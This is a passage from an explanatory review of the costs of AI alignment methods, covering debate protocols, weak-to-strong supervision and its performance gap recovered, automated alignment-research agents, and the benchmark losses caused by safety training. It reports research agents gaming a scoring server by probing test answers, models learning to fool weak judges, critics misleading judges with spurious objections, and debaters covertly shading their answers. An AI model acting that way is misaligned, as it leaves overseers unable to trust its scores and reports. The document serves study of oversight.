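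Rebutting the lie can now take far more computation than finding the answer, and this overhead factor doubles with every level. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA, rather than everything in PSPACE. MA roughly covers the conclusions with a proof short enough for a debater to write out and a checker to go through in full. Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments that were similarly hard to rebut for all the physics questions they had been studying, so the problem doesn't seem to be confined to cryptography.

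### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines doubly-efficient debate so that the honest debater must win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge must be faster still. The paper models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The debaters predict its answers from what they have learned, and only the judge consults real people.

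In the bounds below, T is the time the computation takes, S is the memory it uses, and *l* is the length of a question to the oracle. The bounds use O-notation, in which O(T) means at most some fixed multiple of T once T is large.

| What the debate checks | Each honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computation with definite human answers | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
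| The same, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(*l* log T) | O(1) |
| Uncertain human answers, with cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + *l* log T) | O(K²) |
| A solution Alice proposes, with definite answers and cross-examination | O(T) | O(*l* log T) | O(1) |

The first row is the halving method. In cross-examination, debaters can question separate copies of each other, and the judge doesn't need to read the whole transcript. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. When the answers are definite, the honest side always wins.

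In all three protocols with definite answers, an honest debater runs the computation about once, so the overhead is a constant factor if one counts the steps of the original computation. The log T factor comes from keeping track of the position in the computation. It grows with the number of steps, but only from 10 to 20 between a thousand steps and a million. In the 2023 paper, unlike in Irving and colleagues' proposal, the debate continues after training, and Alice's output is trusted only if Bob raises no objection. A developer would therefore pay to run both debaters on every task.

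Debate requires many more human judgements when the human answers are uncertain. The theorem then requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of a "yes" to each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of a "yes" at the end shifts by less than K points. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap. A fragile computation can have a K as large as T, and the theorem guarantees a saving in judgements only if K is well below √T.

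O-notation also omits some very large constants, including the one in O(K²). If the judge has to settle a disputed step, the protocol calls for $192d^2\ln 100$ samples of human opinion, where $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$. With $K = 1$, that is about 20 million human judgements for one step. An honest debater predicts up to $192d^2\ln(100T)$ answers for *every* step, which is about 80 million if there are a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these numbers to make a proof work, and a practical version might need far fewer.

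*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. For any yes-or-no function that a circuit of s logic gates can compute, the judge needs at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, which is at most 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, every protocol requires the judge to read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. The debaters are again assumed to have unlimited computing power, so the result shows that judging can take little time but doesn't address how much computation the debaters need.

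The most serious limit on doubly-efficient debate is that T measures the length of a computation people could check step by step, while an AI system may know the answer by a much shorter route. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-checkable version can be far too long for the AI to produce even when the AI's own version is short. Suppose a system recognises a disease from a scan in 1,000 steps, but the full written justification takes 10 million. The honest debater then needs at least 10,000 times as many steps as the ideal counterpart, even if its overhead relative to T is only a constant factor.

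### Betting on where the mistake is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and bets that it is too high or too low. They repeat this for d levels, until a person judges the last subclaim. If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side knows which, Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. Alice can't find a probability that is badly wrong, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

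The main theorem needs two assumptions to guarantee that an honest Alice does well. Her argument must be provable, meaning that some algorithm available to her answers the original question and every subquestion correctly. It must also be ρ-stable: if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If each assumption holds on a share 1 − γ of questions, with γ below 1/2, then on at least 1 − 2γ of them an honest Alice has an expected payoff of at least

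$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

against any Bob. For every strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is also a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where η is a margin of error. This Bob is a circuit of size $O(q2^{3q}nd^2/\eta^2)$ that can call on Alice's own algorithms at each gate, and n is the length of the question. The second guarantee doesn't need stability, so the protocol can reject a sound argument that is too delicate, but on average it doesn't reward false ones. An earlier version defined stability differently and had an error in this theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

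One debate takes $O(q2^{3q}nd^3/\eta^2)$ calls to the debaters' algorithms. The analysis treats q, the number of subclaims, as a constant, but $q2^{3q}$ is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 10 billion for ten. The margin η also adds many calls. The proof that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in equilibrium uses η = ε/ρ^(d+1). If each claim rests on two out of three pieces of evidence, ρ is 2. With ten levels and a target of 95% accuracy, the factor 1/η² alone is about 42 billion, while the whole argument has only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 end points, so writing it out would take far less computation. On these bounds, debate can take less computation than writing out a large argument only if q is greater than ρ², so the overhead is polynomial but in general still a large factor.

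A simpler protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes much of this overhead. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to pursue. In the paper's example, Alice says that most of 99 published papers support her claim. If she says two-thirds of them do when the majority is actually against her, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support her, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says exactly 50 do, one bad paper would overturn the result and Bob would have to check them all, so the rules let him win by pointing out that her argument is this sensitive.

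Here ρ is 4 for the two-thirds majority, and Bob catches a lie with probability at least $1/\rho^d$ in each debate. Repeating the debate $O(\rho^d \log n)$ times makes a lie very unlikely to survive. With three levels, Bob catches a liar at least once in 64 debates on average, and has a 99% chance of catching one within 293 debates. Checking the full argument would mean looking at 99³ = 970,299 end points. The guarantee also holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the prover-estimator protocol Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

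Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, because finding a flawed subclaim takes at least on the order of $\rho^d$ queries. For the expense claims, a total is right only if both halves are right, so ρ = 2. With d = 10, $\rho^d$ is 1,024, which is what Bob used anyway. That is no burden if finding the answer also takes 1,024 steps, but for an AI system with a shortcut, it is overhead by a large factor that grows with the length of the argument.

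If arguments are robust, a developer may not need an opposing AI system. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, objected that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of which is truthful. They gave single-AI protocols for computations whose result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. One protocol needs only O(1/ε) human answers if the AI is limited to polynomial computing power. They also cited a proof by other researchers that no single-AI protocol of this kind works for every computation, so fragile arguments still need an opponent or a full check.

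### What the theorems leave out

All these results assume that somebody can break the question into steps. Barnes and Christiano distinguished knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in data, and debate is designed for the first. An experienced doctor may be right to be 90% sure of a diagnosis without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check. The theorems give no finite overhead for such a case, because the honest side has no checkable argument to present.

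The theorems also assume that whatever people would say about a single step is true. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would believe what they already wanted to believe, and 2026 work by Voudouris and colleagues shows that systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites that result and describes the experimental evidence on debate as mixed. In early tests, short debates about a text that the judge couldn't read in full didn't improve accuracy. In a later test, where the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, debate worked better than advice from a single consultant. The difference that the paper reports between people and weaker AI models is a reason for caution about experiments that use an AI judge, which are much cheaper to run.

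The proved overhead also excludes training. A theorem can show that a winning strategy exists without showing that training will find it. In the prover-estimator proof, the procedure that constructs Bob requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find, so nobody could run it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides the best measurement so far. It reports training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Peak accuracy was 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution, and 74.7% when it also saw a critique by the same model acting as opponent. Training on the correct answers, a stand-in for the ideal, reached 77.3%. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last of these, leaving a shortfall of 2.6 points. Its larger benefit was stability, since accuracy stayed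 near its peak as training went on, whereas without an opponent the model learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell. This matters because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

Debate also trained more slowly. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. If progress were proportional to both, which it seldom is, debate would need eight times as many training steps. They also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because in early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Both results count against the assumption that honest arguments win by default with today's judges.

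Even a debater who wins honestly may not be as useful as the ideal counterpart. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) pointed out that a correct answer usually has many true arguments for it, and a debater with another aim can choose among them. An AI that correctly defends a drug's safety could cite only the studies that also make its manufacturer look good. They showed that in the 2023 protocol for uncertain answers, a debater can shade its probabilities slightly in every round without affecting who wins, and that the information it passes on this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They proposed checking several rounds at once for persistent bias. This leaves less room for shading and requires no extra sampling from the debaters in each round, but it gives the judge more work.

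## Weak supervisors and strong models: the share of a performance gap recovered

Debate tries to make human verdicts more reliable. But unreliable verdicts may be enough if a capable model already has the ability to do a task and training only needs to bring it out. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea at OpenAI by having a small language model supervise a much larger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

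This is the closest laboratory version of a comparison with the ideal counterpart, because it measures the same model under two kinds of training. The experiment goes like this:

1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. They train a strong pretrained model on those flawed labels.
3. They train another copy of the strong model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, and it stands in for a model that applies all its ability to the task.

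Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the weak supervisor to the ceiling that the strong model covers when it learns from weak labels:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20 = 0.75. A strong model that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

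It isn't obvious that the PGR should ever be above zero. Training rewards the strong model for reproducing its weak supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, so with unlimited data the model should learn to copy the supervisor perfectly. Burns and colleagues hoped that with limited data it would instead learn the task that the labels imperfectly describe.

### What the 2023 experiments recovered

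The models shared GPT-4's general design and pretraining data, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. They did three kinds of task: 22 language benchmarks turned into yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move, and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer).

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | Best simple improvement |
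|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even across very large gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Higher with intermediate models, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Roughly 0.1 to 0.2 higher after extra training on the text of the conversations |

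The improvement on the language benchmarks came from a confidence loss, which rewards the strong model for sticking to its own opinion. In place of the usual training objective, Burns and colleagues used

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

where CE (cross-entropy) is a penalty for disagreement, $f$ is the strong model's prediction, $f_w$ is the supervisor's label and $\hat f$ is the strong model's own prediction rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 early in training, so most of the weight was on the model's own view. The rounding always turned half of each batch into "yes", which is reasonable only if about half the correct answers are "yes".

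For chess, a small model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised the next, and so on up to the largest. The same method helped little on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modelling.

Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers align chatbots, so its low PGR is the most worrying result. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as the strong model began to learn its supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at peak accuracy raised the PGR by about 0.05, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

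Researchers at EleutherAI later tested open models on 21 language datasets and found that the strong models consistently outperformed their weak supervisors. Most of their attempts to improve the method failed, and only a version of the confidence loss showed signs of consistent benefit.

### Turning a share into a compute factor

A PGR of 0.75 doesn't say how much a developer has lost in computation. To find out, take the strong model's score on weak labels, 75% in the example, and look for a smaller model that gets 75% when trained on correct answers. The developer has paid for the large model and received the performance of the small one, so the compute-equivalent overhead is

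$$\frac{\text{training compute of the strong model}}{\text{training compute of the matching smaller model}} - 1$$

Burns and colleagues didn't calculate this ratio, but they found that GPT-4, trained with labels from a GPT-2-level model and the confidence loss, came close to GPT-3.5-level performance on the language benchmarks. Weak supervision therefore reduced performance about as much as cutting training compute from GPT-4's level to GPT-3.5's would.

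The same PGR can correspond to very different factors, because extra computation helps more on some tasks than on others. In this invented example, the models were all trained on correct answers, and the weak supervisor used 1/10,000 of the strong model's compute:

| Share of the strong model's compute | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 1/1,000 | 62% | 75% |
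| 1/10 | 70% | 79% |
| 1/2 | 75% | 79.5% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |

A strong model that scores 75% when trained on weak labels has a PGR of 0.75 and loses five points of accuracy on both tasks. On task A it matches a model with half its compute, so the overhead is 100%. On task B it matches a model with a thousandth of its compute, so the overhead is 99,900%. The overhead is larger on task B because gaining those five points there takes far more compute.

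Leike's conversion into inference computation doesn't avoid this problem for yes-or-no questions, because a scorer that could pick the right answer from several samples would already have answered the question.

The size of the gap matters too. Suppose accuracy rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. If the strong model used $10^G$ times as much compute as its supervisor and the PGR is $p$, the strong model costs $10^{(1-p)G}$ times as much as the smaller model it matches:

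| PGR | Strong model used 10 times the compute | 10,000 times | 10 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.9 | 3,981 | 2.0 million |
| 0.50 | 3.2 | 100 | 3,162 |
| 0.80 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The middle column applies to a plan that Burns and colleagues sketched, in which weak supervision has to bridge a gap of at most about four orders of magnitude. With a gap of that size, even the impressive recovered share of 0.8 requires 6.3 times as much compute.

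If the PGR stays constant, the overhead factor therefore grows with the strong model's compute. People don't become more capable when developers train larger models, so the gap between them and the models keeps widening, and at a PGR of 0.8 each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the overhead factor by another 1.6. The factor would stay at 2 only if the PGR rose from 0.70 in the first column to 0.92 in the second and 0.96 in the third. In the 2023 experiments, PGR rose with the size of the strong model on language benchmarks but fell in chess.

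The gap could also be measured by how much larger the strong model would have to be to reach the original ceiling while still learning from weak labels. In chess, it might not reach that ceiling at any size, because accuracy flattened out as the strong models grew.

An image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues shows why the PGR alone is a poor guide to which system is better. The supervisor, an old classifier called AlexNet, was 56.6% accurate. One student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. A stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of only 0.42. The stronger student's accuracy was higher than even the first student's ceiling, so a developer should choose it despite its lower PGR, unless it costs far more to run.

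### AI agents search for better methods

By 2026, AI systems were doing this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run experiments, a forum for sharing results and a server that returned the PGR of any predictions they submitted. The main task was to predict which chat replies people prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI had recovered the smallest share of the gap. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion.

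Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. If the two models differed only in size, a PGR of 0.23 would correspond to a cost factor of about 5 under the straight-line rule, and 0.97 to about 1.06. But the models also come from different generations, so the real gap in compute is probably wider than their sizes suggest.

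The agents' best method transferred fairly well to new data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The code result was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse, because it relied on the answers the strong model gave before any training, which were much poorer for code.

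One of the agents' methods did not transfer to a production model. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may not have been tested on Sonnet 4. They suspect that they elicited the model's own opinion too crudely, by only having it choose A or B in a single step.

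The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test questions. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random starting point, kept the best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified hacks of this kind, but the results on mathematics and code are still better evidence, because the researchers allowed changes only to the settings of the agents' methods in those tests.

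PGR also doesn't measure how much compute a method uses. One method with a PGR of 0.93 averages the predictions of 16 separately trained models, each of which evaluates the two replies in both orders. Each comparison therefore takes 32 evaluations, whereas a single model could use one. A developer could perhaps train one model to imitate the average, but would then need to measure the new model's PGR.

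The $18,000 search would be a trivial additive overhead if it produced a method that worked everywhere, but the cost would recur if every new model and task needed its own search. A more serious limitation is that the server needed correct answers to calculate the PGR, while weak supervision is meant for tasks where nobody has them. Anthropic chose this research problem partly because it has an objective score, and hopes that methods found this way will carry over to tasks without one.

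*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) applied the same approach to ten failures, including deception and flattery, and the best methods reduced all ten on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen. Each score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that a method covers, so it doesn't compare the model with the best it could do itself. A method was rejected for reducing general ability only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay below the original model's score. This rules out a large performance tax on three general tests, but a small one could pass, and the check doesn't measure its size.

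### Buying some correct answers

Correct answers are often expensive rather than unobtainable. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed budget between cheap, flawed labels and expensive, correct ones. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and of a weak one at 10 cents, in an imaginary currency, since correct labels for really hard problems could cost far more. An 8-billion-parameter model learned first from the weak labels and then from the correct ones:

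| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

The best strategy is to buy only weak labels on a very small budget, a mixture of weak and correct labels on a medium one, and only correct labels on a large one. At $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with about half the money spent on each.

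An ideal counterpart needs no labels to do its best, so the entire labelling cost is overhead. But a developer pays it once per task, however often the model then does the task, so the cost is additive. Raising accuracy from 77% to 87% takes sixteen times the budget, which might still be cheap compared with training a larger model. Putting two worked examples in each prompt also raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%, at no extra labelling cost.

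Larger models may need fewer correct labels. On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, though its earlier training may have made the exam unusually easy for it. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence. They tested only two-way classification and didn't study how many labels a developer needs for more than 99% accuracy, which matters when a single mistake could do serious harm.

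### No correct answers at all

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for drawing out a model's knowledge without correct answers to the task itself. Some use no labels, such as contrast-consistent search, which looks inside the model for a signal that confidently gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. The agents' method that scored 0.93 starts from the same technique. Other methods train on an easy task with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the result carries over to hard tasks.

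These methods had done well on standard benchmarks, but Canavan and colleagues thought the benchmarks were too tidy. They changed three things:

- **A misleading cue.** They added a note to mathematics problems saying that a professor agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When the task was to say whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
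- **Imbalanced examples.** The task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. The measure was the chance that a random malicious sequence looks more suspicious than a random safe one, where guessing gives 0.5. Only one method got above 0.75. It was the one trained on comparing numbers, which never used the imbalanced examples, and it reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.
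- **Unanswerable questions.** They mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, about which a model should be unsure. They then measured how much of the total variation in the scores came from the mathematics. A method equally confident about both kinds gets 50%, and none of the methods got as much as 60%.

Imbalance didn't always hurt performance. Some methods did as well or better on mathematics when given only wrong solutions, though they did worse when given only right ones. Combining several methods helped in some cases, but not reliably.

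Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training itself, so these results don't directly lower any of the PGR figures. But they point out that it uses a similar kind of confidence loss. The 2023 version of that loss assumes that the answers are balanced, and Burns and colleagues had seen related losses fail on very unbalanced data. A developer without correct answers couldn't detect such a failure or measure the resulting overhead, because there would be no ceiling to compare with.

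### Do small models make human mistakes?

The usual objection to these experiments is that a small model's errors differ from a person's. A small model errs because it lacks ability, and its errors may have little pattern for a larger model to learn. People make systematic errors, which a model pretrained on human writing may predict very well. That model could then learn to imitate its supervisor's answers, including the errors, and the high PGRs from 2023 would be misleading.

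Burns and colleagues raised this objection and thought the problem might inflate their results. They found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, which is encouraging only if the same holds for human errors. To test what happens when copying is easy, they added the supervisor's opinion to every question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. When they instead flipped correct labels at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels, since the errors had no pattern to learn.

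OpenAI also worried that pretraining text already contains examples of people doing these tasks well, which would make the ability easier to bring out than a superhuman one. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because its student models saw no labels in pretraining and still recovered about half the performance gap. OpenAI maintained that the setup captures some key difficulties of aligning superhuman models, despite its differences from that case.

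Later work mostly supports the view that the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to complementary knowledge, since a student can outperform a more accurate supervisor's labels if the two have learned different things. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) identifies the harmful errors as those in patterns that the strong model represents well and the weak model doesn't. If this also holds for human supervisors, the loss would be greatest where an AI system detects patterns that they can't.

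In Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a simplified mathematical model makes the limit explicit. Let $d$ be the distance between the student's current rule and the correct one. Once pretraining has brought the student close enough, the pull towards the correct rule is at least

$$\mu d^2 - \varphi d$$

where μ is the strength of the pull from correct answers and φ bounds the supervisor's systematic bias. This is positive only while $d$ is greater than φ/μ, so the guarantee of further progress ends there. Random errors average out and don't contribute to φ, but systematic ones do, and collecting more labels from the same supervisor doesn't reduce them. Yao and colleagues also examined hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of real language models, and found that students began to outperform their supervisors only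 after enough pretraining.

Better methods can remove some of the loss. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that throwing out examples with wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, which hurts the student on hard problems. Improving both the labels and the questions raised the PGR on mathematics, to as much as 1.0 for some models. The supervisors were still language models, however. Burns and colleagues suggested checking more directly by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results look the same.

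## Safety training of language models: losses on other tasks

To measure the performance gap recovered, researchers have to train a second copy of the strong model on correct answers. Most work on the alignment tax takes a simpler approach and defines the tax as the drop in a model's benchmark scores after safety training.

The reference system is then the model before safety training, which may or may not be a fair reference. The method is easy, so many such measurements exist, and the results range from an average loss of 31 points to a clear gain.

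### From prompts to human feedback

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) first tested about the mildest safety method possible, a 4,600-word prompt placed before each question. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. With it, the smaller models wrote significantly worse code, but the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, wrote better code. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss that was about the same at every model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores far more than the prompt did, so such a small loss doesn't mean much. Askell and colleagues also warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

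The prompt also takes up space, which these scores don't measure. The models could read only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and at the usual ratio of words to tokens, the prompt filled about three-quarters of that. Askell and colleagues trained some models to behave as if the prompt were there. This freed the space, but human raters chose the models with the real prompt about 53% of the time.

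Training with human feedback changes a model much more than a prompt does, and it caused clearer losses on other tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was trained. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on choosing sensible continuations of a text (HellaSwag) and on translating French into English.

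Ouyang and colleagues then mixed the reinforcement learning with further training on ordinary pretraining text. This reduced the losses on every test, and the contractors liked the answers just as much. The model now scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still below it on reading comprehension and translation. They also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores. Much of the loss on other tasks therefore seems to have come from forgetting, which continued training on pretraining text can prevent.

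The alignment tax was negative on the prompts that customers sent. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. If size is the resource that matters, this is an overhead of about −99%, since the preferred model is 1/135 as large.

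InstructGPT had a positive alignment tax on tests such as SQuAD and DROP but a negative one on customer prompts, because customers mostly used the model for other tasks. Generating text made up 45.6% of customer prompts and brainstorming another 11.2%, while answering questions about a supplied passage, the skill SQuAD and DROP test, made up only 2.6%. Most customers gained from switching to InstructGPT, but a firm that used the model only to look up clauses in contracts might well have lost.

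Another remedy is to average the parameters of the model before and after training:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + a\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

With *a* = 0.5, every parameter is halfway between its old and new values. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared a wide range of remedies and found averaging particularly effective. They improved on it by choosing a different *a* for different layers of the network, to get as much alignment as possible for a given tax.

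*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a slight loss remains even with such remedies. It also defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. This definition assumes there will always be a loss, but the HellaSwag result is already a counterexample for one task.

### Reasoning models

The largest losses come from reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version of the training data, the reasoning before each refusal was always the same short sentence saying that the model should not answer. In the other, the reasoning discussed the request at length. The tests were competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader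 set of mathematics problems (MATH500). The last column shows the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

| Stage | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Plus short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
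| Plus reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost 30.9 points, more than it had gained from reasoning training. By the simplified best-of-n calculation, it would need at least four samples per question to get back to 91.6% on MATH500, an overhead of 300%. The safety training took ten minutes on eight processors, so the scheme has almost no development tax, but its performance tax is very large.

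The model trained on reasoned refusals lost only 7.1 points on average, but that figure is uncertain because AIME has just 30 problems. Its fall from 40% to 30% on AIME is a difference of three problems, which account for almost half of the average loss. Scores fell on all three tests, so a real loss is likely, but its size could easily be a few points more or less. This version still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the model did before it learned to reason.

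Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other 32-billion-parameter models, using only GPQA. Training on the short refusals lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. With reasoned refusals, a DeepSeek model lost one point and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A model called LIMO lost eight points and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off between reasoning and safety as seemingly unavoidable in this kind of pipeline, but with reasoned refusals LIMO's score fell without any gain in safety.

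They suspect the DeepSeek model lost so little because a related model had written the reasoned refusals, so the training text resembled its own output. The length of the reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites other work in which shorter safety reasoning gave the better trade-off.

These results are better read as the losses from a careless procedure than as those a competent developer would see. The safety training contained only refusals, although Ouyang and colleagues had shown three years earlier that mixing in other material prevents much of the loss. Huang and colleagues also used only supervised training, in which the model copies example answers, and said that reinforcement learning might give different results.

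### Removing the harmful part of each training step

Training changes a model in many small steps. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce errors fastest. A step that makes the model safer may also move it in a direction that makes it worse at mathematics. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tries to remove that part of the step. The method calculates gradients for small samples of general tasks, and subtracts from the safety gradient $g$ whatever lies along those directions:

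$$\tilde g = g - UU^{\top}g$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general-task gradients. If the only such vector is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (0.6, 0.8), the model moves along (0, 0.8). Samples of 100 to 200 examples per ability were enough, but the vectors go out of date as the model changes, so the program has to recalculate them every few steps.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after two stages of safety training:

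| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
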